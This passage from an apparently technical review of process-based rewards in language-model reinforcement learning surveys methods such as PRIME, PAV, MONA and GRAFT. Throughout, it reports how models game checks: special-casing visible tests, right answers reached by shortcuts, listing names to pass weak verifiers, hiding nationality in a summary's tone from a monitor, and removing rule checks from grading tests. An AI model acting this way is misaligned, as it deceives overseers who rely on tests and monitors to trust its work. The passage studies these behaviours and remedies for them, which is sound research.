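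The method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), trains the verifier on Math-Shepherd's data. Training raises the predicted chance of success for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, while also raising the probability assigned to the first wrong step in a wrong answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues then used the verifier to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

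| Step reward | No checked answers in training | With checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7 |
| Ordinary process verifier | 36.9 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| PRIME | – | 44.5 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |

With ordinary verifiers, the policy learned to write long, repetitive answers, and its accuracy fell as the reward rose. This did not happen with CRM, and training with the CRM verifier alone gave better results than training with checked answers alone. The lead was 4.8 points, but its size is uncertain because 2.2 of those points come from a difference of four problems on the 2024 AIME.

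The result is surprising because CRM without checked answers has nothing to correct the verifier. Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, but the potential doesn't end at zero. The rewards for an answer add up to the logarithm of the verifier's prediction, so a policy can still gain by finding wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. A policy could also gain by stopping early, because an answer that ends before making any mistake earns the maximum reward of zero unless the verifier detects that it is unfinished. These runs showed no such collapse, but the theory does not explain why.

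### Updating the verifier during training

Retraining an ordinary step verifier requires new step labels. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, which instead uses the labels that the outcome check already gives to every answer the policy writes.

PRIME's verifier is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$. Its reward for each token $y_t$ compares the probability that the verifier gives the token with the probability that a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives it:

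$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.05, a token earns about 0.035 if the verifier assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole answer. Training raises this score if the answer passed the check and lowers it if the answer failed. The formula comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which proves that a verifier trained this way on outcomes alone also learns scores for the steps.

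In each round, the policy writes four answers per problem, the check grades them, and the verifier trains on the grades. The policy then trains on the outcome reward plus the token rewards. After 240 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for outcome rewards alone. The gain varied with the learning algorithm and was only 1.7 points with GRPO. PRIME also reached the same training reward as outcome rewards alone in 40% as many rounds.

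Cui and colleagues compared frozen and updated verifiers by measuring how often each one scored a right answer above a wrong one. They trained one verifier beforehand on 500,000 extra answers and then froze it. It was accurate at first, but its accuracy fell steadily as the policy changed. When they updated the same verifier during training, it became more accurate and produced a better policy. A verifier that started as a copy of the untrained policy did better still. They suggest that it suited the policy because it had learned only from the policy's own answers.

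This is the most direct evidence that updates can keep a verifier from falling behind the policy. It is less clear that step-by-step credit explains PRIME's gains. Let $v_t$ be the sum of the token rewards up to token $t$, and $v_T$ the sum for the whole answer. Without discounting, PRIME credits token $t$ with the outcome plus $v_T - v_{t-1}$. Cui and colleagues also tried using $v_{t-1}$ only as a baseline, crediting the token with the outcome minus $v_{t-1}$, and this worked much less well. The two versions differ only by $v_T$. Apart from keeping the scales consistent, this term scores the whole answer, as an outcome reward model does.

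### The case for outcome rewards alone

If an outcome check is needed to keep the model from exploiting the process verifier, it may be simpler to leave out the verifier. The Chinese company DeepSeek took this view in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its first widely used reasoning model. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned from rule-based checks of its answers and formatting. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also learned to check its work and try other approaches, although it was not rewarded specifically for either.

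DeepSeek gave two reasons for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they score outcomes or steps. It had found that policies hack them in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates training. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, DeepSeek also cited the difficulty of defining a single step in general reasoning and of judging whether an intermediate step is correct.

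DeepSeek used learned reward models to make R1 more helpful and less harmful in general conversation. It used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

PRIME addresses the objection about retraining, and its token rewards avoid the need to define steps. But developers can also deal with sparse rewards by sampling more answers. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time fails every attempt in 66% of groups of eight, 44% of groups of 16 and 4% of groups of 64. Sampling more answers takes extra computation, but so does using a verifier, and sampling keeps the outcome check as the only source of reward.

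Outcome rewards still seem to be the norm. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most training of this kind rewards only a correct final answer. But they are outside researchers making a general remark, and developers may use process rewards without saying so. DeepSeek returned to a learned verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs that have no final answer to check.

### What would separate the two positions

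A fair comparison would give both methods the same total computation. PROGRS used fewer answers per problem than its strongest baseline, but its reported efficiency figures exclude the computation needed to run the verifier. By a common rule of thumb, reading a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. If a 7-billion-parameter verifier reads each answer once, eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy require about as much computation as 17 without a verifier. On this estimate, the outcome-only run with 16 answers used nearly as much computation as PROGRS, which beat it by 4.1 points.

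The comparison should also include problems that the policy almost never solves, where sampling more answers stops being practical. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 94% of groups of 64 answers contain no right answer. Agrawal and colleagues came closest to this test when they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only on the 2,969 MATH problems that it still failed after an epoch of GRPO. Average accuracy was 14.9% with outcome rewards and 24.7% with VeriGate, so the verifier helped on these problems. However, training with outcome rewards on all of MATH gave 24.8%, so a developer could have done equally well by including easier problems. If process rewards are worth their risks, they should eventually let a policy solve problems that it cannot learn to solve by adding easier problems or sampling more answers.

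Finally, the verifier should be no stronger than the policy. In most of these experiments, a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained a much smaller model, which may have learned from the verifier's greater knowledge as well as from better credit for its steps. The gains from VeriGate and PROGRS shrank or disappeared when the policy was as large as the verifier. PAPO's average gain in mathematics instead grew with the size of the policy, from 2.1 points at 3 billion parameters to 4.9 at 14 billion. However, its 20-billion-parameter judge was larger than any of the policies and was given a reference solution.

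## When the outcome check itself can be gamed

If the outcome check accepts a bad answer, a progress reward favours the steps that lead to that answer. This risk is greatest in programming, where the check is usually a few tests that cover only part of what the user wants.

### A step that special-cases the tests

Suppose an agent has to write a function and can see the tests that will be used to grade it. From the current prefix, the prover passes the tests 30% of the time. The table shows four steps the agent could take next.

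| Next step | Prover's chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Write a correct helper function | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Return the expected output for each visible test input | 1.00 | +0.70 |
| Fix a bug that no test covers | 0.30 | 0 |
| Introduce a bug that no test covers | 0.30 | 0 |

*All numbers are invented for illustration.*

Special-casing the tests earns 3.5 times as much reward as the honest step. A less obvious problem, shown in the last two rows, is that fixing a bug and adding one earn the same reward where the tests have a gap.

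Outcome rewards also reinforce the exploit, but only when the policy makes it work. Suppose the policy is less skilled than the prover and often breaks the program later on, so it passes the tests 10% of the time after the honest step and 40% of the time after the exploit. With outcome rewards alone, the two steps earn 0.1 and 0.4 on average, and the exploit earns nothing in the 60% of attempts that fail. With PAV's effective reward and $\alpha = 5$, the averages are 1.1 and 3.9, and the exploit earns 3.5 even in a failed attempt. PAV speeds up learning by reinforcing useful steps from failed attempts, so it should speed up the learning of exploits in the same way.

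An inaccurate verifier might prevent this. PAV's verifier learns from the prover's answers, so if the prover never special-cases tests, the verifier may not predict that special-casing will succeed. But retraining the verifier on the policy's answers, the usual remedy when a policy has drifted, would teach it that the exploit works. When the outcome check is flawed, a more accurate verifier therefore gives exploits more reward, so a failure of the argument's fourth premise does more harm when the third holds.

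### Right answers by the wrong method

In mathematics, a match with a stored answer does not show how the model reached that answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often frontier models use a shortcut, such as a search or a guess, in place of the step a problem is meant to test. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated that they lay near 200,162 and tested nearby odd numbers until it found them. In another, a model stopped trying to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope and recalled that the answer is a parabola.

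Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Ren and colleagues used 180 of these to refine the instructions for a panel of three frontier models, which judged solutions by majority vote without seeing the reference answers. No model judged its own solutions. The panel agreed with the experts on 75% of the 300 solutions. It caught 61% of the shortcuts the experts had found, and it wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions.

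The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The table covers the two harder groups together.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | All answers flagged (%) | Correct answers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 22.7 | 23.9 |
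| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 38.2 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 |

Ren and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds because the panel flagged slightly fewer solutions than the experts did. The panel and the experts disagreed often enough that small differences between models mean little.

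Whether a shortcut counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. Someone who only needs the six primes can accept a search. The shortcut matters if the developer takes a right answer as evidence that the model can do the mathematics. Ren and colleagues told three of the models to derive their answers or decline. Their strictest prompt cut the share of flagged answers from 22.3% to 6.9%, but it also cut accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3% and the share of answers that were both right and properly derived from 34.7% to 31.3%. Shortcuts account for a little more than half of the lost accuracy, and the rest came from problems the models had been solving properly.

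Checking each step for mistakes does not distinguish well between correct answers that relied on shortcuts and those that didn't. A step checker flagged 85% of the answers with shortcuts, but also 53% of those without. A numerical search can be free of errors and still skip the reasoning that the problem was testing. A progress reward does not discourage shortcuts, since it rewards even a bare guess that raises the chance of success.

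Ren and colleagues conjecture that models learn these habits from training that rewards only a matching final answer, because guessing and checking then always beats giving up. They say this still needs to be tested in a controlled training experiment. Their comparisons of successive model versions show no consistent trend. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

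### Training against a weak check

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, ran an experiment of this kind on logic puzzles. The model reads descriptions of several trains and has to find a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A weak checker accepts any output that labels the given trains correctly, so the model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter checker first renames all the trains and cars, so that a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

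The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one with each checker. Partway through training, the copy trained with the weak checker began to score differently under the two checkers, and the gap kept growing. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the strict checker.

Some public models also gave shortcut answers. GPT-5-mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gave none at all. Across all models, 40 shortcuts came from the ten easiest levels of the benchmark and 458 from the ten hardest. GPT-5 sometimes made its list look like a rule by writing that a train goes east if it has this car, or that car, and so on through the named cars. Helff and colleagues studied only this type of puzzle, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

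Training with a weak check doesn't always make a model exploit it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small programming models on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or newer ones (roughly a hundred per task). The original tests often rewarded wrong programs. Of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the newer tests, 48% were definitely wrong, but many of the others failed because the newer tests were faulty. Rewarded programs that failed the newer tests did not become more common over 400 training steps. On new tasks, the model trained with the newer tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher than the one trained with the original tests.

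The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing errors through without teaching new ones. The result may have differed on the puzzles because listing the trains works on every one, whereas each gap in the Python tests rewards a different wrong program. The models in this study were also small (1 to 1.5 billion parameters). EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* likewise reports that Qwen models learned to exploit coding tests very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

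Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack the company's production coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe a partial replication at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

The most direct remedy is to repair the check before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. This audit needs little compute, and it predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, which means feeding a checker many odd inputs to expose its flaws. It warns about checkers that run only visible tests or that accept a program's printed output as proof that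 it works. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, but also that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

### Rewarding approval instead of outcomes

Another remedy is to stop basing step rewards on outcomes. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turn Uesato and colleagues' idea of judging each action by itself into a training method and test it.

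MONA leaves later rewards out of a step's credit, which has only two terms:

$$G_h = r^{I}(s_h, a_h) + r^{A}(s_h, a_h)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. Training credits each step with only these two terms, so an early step that sets up a later exploit gets no credit for the reward the exploit earns.

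The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues say this rules out several automatic ways of producing step scores, including Math-Shepherd's sampled completions. PAV's labels come from the same kind of sampling.

#### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another when its code passed. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had something to improve. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, it earned less reward and wrote better code. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the code's reward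 also counted towards the test-writing step.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made the loan decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For two applicants with the same finances, it described the Welsh applicant's debts as very low but warned that the English applicant had an "extremely low margin". A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

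The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, so an agent that planned far enough ahead could earn more reward by obstructing the camera and pushing in two blocks. An agent trained with MONA did not learn this exploit. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, however, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task at all, and if it planned too far ahead, it learned the exploit.

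#### What MONA costs

A model trained with MONA can learn only plans whose steps look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers therefore do not recommend MONA for current systems, but present it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

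MONA also does not prevent exploits that need only one step, such as special-casing the visible tests, which Farquhar and colleagues list among the method's limitations. If passing the tests earns an immediate reward, a model that special-cases them still receives that reward. The overseer then has to notice the exploit and disapprove strongly enough to outweigh the reward.

### How PAV differs from MONA

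PAV's progress term ignores later steps, as MONA does, but PAV's scores come from outcomes. Suppose the prover has a 60% chance of passing before it writes any tests, 90% with an easy set of tests and 40% with a varied set. The easy set then earns a progress reward of +0.30, and the varied set earns −0.20. With MONA, both sets would earn the same reward, because the overseer's approval depends only on whether the tests are valid and correct.

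PAV's effective reward also has an outcome term. Even if the prover gave no credit for setting up an exploit, this term would reward the set-up whenever the policy then completed the exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues tested something close to PAV's process term. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's approval with the result a frozen model reached when it finished the task from the summary. The policy could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to influence the frozen model through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. A frozen prover could be influenced in the same way.

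A prover offers some protection if it is very unlikely to complete an exploit, because the steps that prepare for the exploit then bring the prover no closer to passing and earn no progress reward. This is another reason to prefer a weak prover, or one that developers have checked for cheating. But the protection has limits, since the frozen model in the loan experiment helped complete the exploit without being trained to.

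Training a verifier to predict outcomes does not remove the problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who relies on a prediction market. Traders who spot the hidden nationality will correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why it scores well. A verifier that predicts whether an answer will pass can make the same mistake, because it was not trained to judge whether the answer should pass.

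MONA therefore handles multi-step exploits better than PAV does, but it loses much of PAV's appeal. PAV relies on sampling completions, which takes few resources and needs no judgement about individual steps, and it can reward a useful step that no overseer would have recognised. A model can serve as MONA's overseer, as one did in the programming experiment, but the policy may then learn to exploit that model's errors.

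### Penalising the exploits that a monitor catches

Developers can also keep the outcome reward and penalise answers that a monitor flags as cheating, but the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an 8-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returned both its solution and the test that graded it. The monitor could detect only one trick, replacing the test with one that always passes. With the penalty, the model stopped using that trick, so the monitor no longer detected any cheating. But in about 26% of its answers, the model removed the part of the test that enforced the rules on which numbers it could use.

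Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and controls where the model stores what it learns. It adds two small sets of parameters to the model. Ordinary answers update both sets, while flagged answers update only one, which the developers delete after training. Because a flag does not lower the reward, the model gains no reward by evading the monitor. In the puzzle experiment, cheating fell to almost zero after the deletion. In a version where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The undetected tricks never became common, probably because the model was already receiving full reward from the trick that the monitor could detect.

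GRAFT can fail if the model cheats on every attempt, because there are then no honest answers to learn from. Deleting parameters can also remove some useful skills. Hu and colleagues (2026) say in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the experiments are limited to small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement learning runs used models of at most 8 billion parameters on tasks with a single reply. Another test trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded answers instead of using reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks on which penalties were known to backfire, so their results do not show how often penalties backfire in practice.

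## Progress rewards in long reasoning and tool use

Most of the training runs described so far involved fairly short solutions to mathematics problems. Reasoning models now write thousands of tokens before they answer, and agents take dozens of actions on websites, in files or in simulated houses. Step rewards should help most on these tasks, where it is hardest to tell which steps mattered. But progress is also harder to estimate, and if the step rewards are badly designed, an agent can collect reward repeatedly by looping through the same actions.

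### What changes in an environment

Yang and colleagues explain that in ordinary text generation, the state is the transcript, which only grows. An agent's transcript also grows, but its environment has a separate state that can return to an earlier one. For example, the agent can walk from the kitchen to the hallway and back, or open a product page and then return to the search results.

Chance matters too, since a good search query can return a useless page. Progress then has to average over the states $s'$ that might follow a step:

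$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[V^{\mu}(s')\bigr] - V^{\mu}(s)$$

The change measured in a single attempt is this average plus random noise, which evens out over many attempts.

Sampled completions, the usual source of labels for a verifier, are also harder to obtain. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file cannot go back and try something else. Even in a simulator that developers can reset, each completion of a long task may take dozens of model calls. Several newer methods therefore estimate progress without restarting the agent.

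### A loop between two rooms

Suppose an agent has to put a hot cup in a cabinet, and its chance of success is 0.3 from the hallway and 0.5 from the kitchen. It has 50 steps and spends them all walking between the two rooms.

| Rule | Hallway to kitchen | Kitchen to hallway | One lap | 25 laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gains only | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +5.0 |
| Reward gains and charge for losses | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

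*All numbers are invented for illustration.*

If training rewards only gains in the chance of success, this agent collects 5.0. An agent that goes straight to the goal collects 1.7: 1 for the outcome and 0.7 for raising the chance of success from 0.3 to 1. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent had found the same loophole. Penalizing losses as well closes it, because the rewards and penalties over a lap then cancel. With a discount factor of 0.95 in the shaping formula, each lap would reduce the agent's reward by about 0.03.

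The cancellation depends on the score returning to its old value when the agent returns to the same place. A verifier that reads the whole transcript may score a long search as if it were a thorough one, so its score for the hallway could rise with every visit. The agent could then gain by circling even though losses count, but by no more than 0.7 in total, because the score cannot exceed 1. The cancellation also requires losses to count in full. If a developer replaces negative rewards with zero, perhaps to encourage exploration, the agent can again gain by circling.

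One-step credit, which PAV uses, breaks the loop differently. Training reinforces the move into the kitchen and discourages the move out, so the agent should learn to stay in the kitchen, where it is more likely to finish the task.

### Long reasoning traces

A reasoning model can also find a correct answer, doubt it, abandon it and then find it again. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for wasted reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They divided its reasoning into segments at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", stopped the model after different numbers of segments and made it answer immediately. In traces with more than 40 segments, accuracy did not rise steadily as the model kept reasoning, and it sometimes fell. Taking a majority vote over several immediate answers often worked better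 than letting the model continue.

Their training method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), adds a progress bonus to the outcome reward. If $x$ is the problem and $z_{0:j}$ is the reasoning up to segment $j$, the bonus for that segment is

$$r_j = J\bigl(\mu \mid x, z_{0:j}\bigr) - J\bigl(\mu \mid x, z_{0:j-1}\bigr)$$

Here $J$ is the probability that the prover $\mu$ gives the right answer if it has to stop reasoning at that point. The prover is the same language model, told in its prompt that time is up. Unlike PAV's prover, which can finish the solution first, MRT's must answer immediately, so a segment that only prepares for a long calculation may earn no reward if the answer is still many steps away.

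Suppose a first attempt raises this chance from 0.2 to 0.8, a needless doubt lowers it to 0.5, and a second check restores it to 0.8. The bonuses are +0.6, −0.3 and +0.3, which add up to 0.6, the same as for the first attempt alone. If only gains counted, the model could earn an extra 0.3 each time it abandoned a good answer and recovered it.

MRT's reward is therefore a true difference, and Qu and colleagues used it in training. In the reinforcement learning version, they stop a trace after a random number of segments and sample several continuations, half of which answer immediately while the other half keep reasoning. The algorithm compares each continuation with the group average, so further reasoning gets credit only if it improves on answering immediately. If immediate answers are right 40% of the time and longer ones 70%, the average is 55%. Further reasoning beats that average by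 15 points, which is half of its 30-point progress.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview (%) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| Outcome reward only | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| Outcome reward with a length penalty | 50.8 | – |
| MRT | 55.9 | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues correctly describe MRT's improvement as two to three times that from outcome rewards, but the difference between the two methods is only about one percentage point, partly because both models had already been trained extensively. MRT made a larger difference to token efficiency, which was about 1.5 times that of outcome-only training and five times that of the original model. A length penalty also shortens answers, but here it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. MRT seems to have removed reasoning that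 was not helping, as a progress reward should.

These measurements would reveal padding but not other kinds of exploitation, such as guessing early. MRT rewards a correct guess because it raises the chance of an immediate right answer. But MRT, like VinePPO, has no learned verifier for the policy to exploit.

### Rewarding a search for the right answer

Search agents usually train on questions with known answers, which allows a much cheaper estimate. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, measure how likely the policy is to write the known answer after each search. Their method, IGPO, computes

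$$p_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi\bigl(a_j \mid q, o_{\le t}, a_{<j}\bigr)\right), \qquad r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

where $q$ is the question, $o_{\le t}$ is everything up to turn $t$, and $a_1, \dots, a_L$ are the tokens of the known answer. $p_t$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring close to zero. If a search raises $p_t$ from 0.05 to 0.40, it earns 0.35, and repeating the search should earn about zero. The final turn instead earns a score for how well the words of the agent's answer match the known answer.

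The agent never has to repeat an action, so irreversible actions are not a problem. Each turn requires one extra pass of the model over the answer, as the follow-up *A²TGPO* (2026) notes.

Wang, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to use Google search, with at most ten turns per question. The table shows average scores (0 to 100) over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Reward in training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
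|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

They conclude from the middle row that the information-gain reward "is not subject to reward hacking". The result is encouraging because the agents improved without an outcome reward. But it shows only that training did not collapse, which doesn't rule out milder exploits, and the formulas suggest one.

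The rewards $r_t$ are true differences, so their sum does not depend on the number of searches. Before adding them up, however, IGPO subtracts the average reward $m$ of all turns in the group and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. With the discount factor of 1 used in the experiments, turn $t$ of an attempt with $T$ turns gets the credit

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k - (T-t+1)\,m\right]$$

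Each idle turn therefore changes the credit of every earlier turn by about $-m/\sigma$. Idling lowers that credit when $m$ is positive and raises it when $m$ is negative, perhaps because every attempt failed and most searches made the right answer seem less likely. With $m = -0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, five idle turns add about 1 to the credit of every turn before them. The model that stopped writing blank lines in Cheng and colleagues' experiments exploited a similar subtraction, in the opposite direction. Subtracting a baseline after adding up the rewards, instead of before, would avoid the problem.

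Other search methods measure a turn's contribution without taking the difference between successive turns:

- *IG-Search* (2026) compares the retrieved documents with randomly chosen ones. A repeated search can therefore look useful again, because the comparison ignores what the agent already knew. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method answered 43.0% of questions exactly right on average, 1.6 points more than the best method that rewarded only whole attempts.
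- *LOTAPO* (2026) deletes a turn and measures how much less likely the known answer becomes. If two searches find the same document, deleting either one changes little, so neither gets much credit.
- *TSPO* (2026) bases its turn rewards on the first time the known answer appears in the retrieved text. An agent cannot collect this milestone twice.
- *InfoPO* (2026) rewards feedback that changes the agent's next action, which does not require a known answer. The change need not be an improvement, though, and the paper looks for one likely exploit, asking users generic open questions.

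### Promise and progress in one verifier

Many agent tasks have no answer whose probability a model could track. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, train a verifier for such tasks. (Choudhury's method has the same name but is separate.) The verifier's prediction $M_t$ estimates the chance of success after step $t$, which Xi and colleagues call promise. Its training loss also includes progress:

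$$\text{loss}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(M_t - \hat Q_t\bigr)^2 + \beta\bigl[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\bigr]^2$$

$\hat Q_t$ is the label for step $t$, and $\beta$ was 1. The second term penalises errors that change from one step to the next. It is zero if the verifier is 0.1 too high at both steps, but 0.04 if the verifier is 0.1 too low before a step and 0.1 too high after it. The penalty should make the difference between two predictions more accurate, which a progress reward depends on.

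The labels come from 16 complete attempts per task, with the values of intermediate steps estimated from the verifier's own later predictions. Restarting the agent from each step instead used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world, and produced slightly worse verifiers.

Xi and colleagues used the verifier mainly to rank actions and finished attempts. In the widest beam search with a 3-billion-parameter agent, success on WebShop was 76.0% with their verifier and 54.5% with one trained only on promise. On BabyAI the two were almost equal, at 89.8% and 89.1%. Each benchmark had 100 tasks or fewer. Beam search also needs an environment that lets the agent try several actions from the same position.

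Progress shapes how the verifier learns, but its output is an estimate of the chance of success, not a progress reward as the method's name suggests. In a short reinforcement learning experiment on BabyAI and TextCraft, a crafting game, the verifier gave steadier improvement than other verifiers. Xi and colleagues did not test for reward hacking there, and mention it only as a possible reason why some other verifiers gave worse results with more search. With a 0.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop, for example, widening the beam lowered the success rate under an outcome reward model from 19.5% to 8.0%.

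### Reading progress off a trained model

Oh and colleagues avoid training a verifier at all. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If training finds the best policy $\pi^*$ under that penalty, then

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right) \quad\text{and so}\quad A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

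A developer can score an action by comparing the probabilities that two existing models give it. If training raised the probability of a tool call from 0.2 to 0.6, the log-ratio is about 1.1. If training lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the log-ratio is about −0.7.

PRIME uses a similar ratio as a reward, but it has to train one of the two models for this purpose. Interpreting the ratio as the reward for a step also requires that only the text changes. When an environment responds unpredictably, the ratio no longer gives that reward. Oh and colleagues prove that it still gives the advantage, which already averages over the possible responses.

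Like progress as Setlur and colleagues define it, this "progress advantage" is a difference between two values, but here the values include the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The score's average over the trained policy's own actions is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models, which is never negative, so adding up scores tends to favour long attempts. Averaging the scores over an attempt instead, one of the options Oh and colleagues consider, removes this bias.

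The formula also assumes that training reached its optimum, which they admit is hard to check for public models. Many training algorithms use no explicit penalty and only clip large changes in probability. Oh and colleagues show that clipping keeps the new policy close to the reference, but a policy can be close without having the exponential form the formula requires.

The scores were used only to select and monitor attempts. On four agent benchmarks, with eight attempts per task, the selected attempts succeeded 38.8% of the time for Gemma4-4B and 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. Choosing at random gave 33.1% and 54.7%, and choosing with ThinkPRM's 14-billion-parameter verifier gave at most 33.6% and 54.9%. The gains came mostly from the shopping and airline-service tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of tool-use tasks, a single attempt without random sampling did better than selecting from eight.

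The method gave mixed results as a monitor. On airline tasks, the chance that it scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 across four models. On retail tasks it was about 0.7, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge reached 0.85 or more for three of the four models. Oh and colleagues chose separately for each task how to combine token scores, which inflates the results, although a single fixed choice also beat the other methods.

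The choice of reference model also matters. In a controlled test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the true reference model picked a successful attempt for all 64 puzzles, while a related base model improved on random choice by only 4.1 points.

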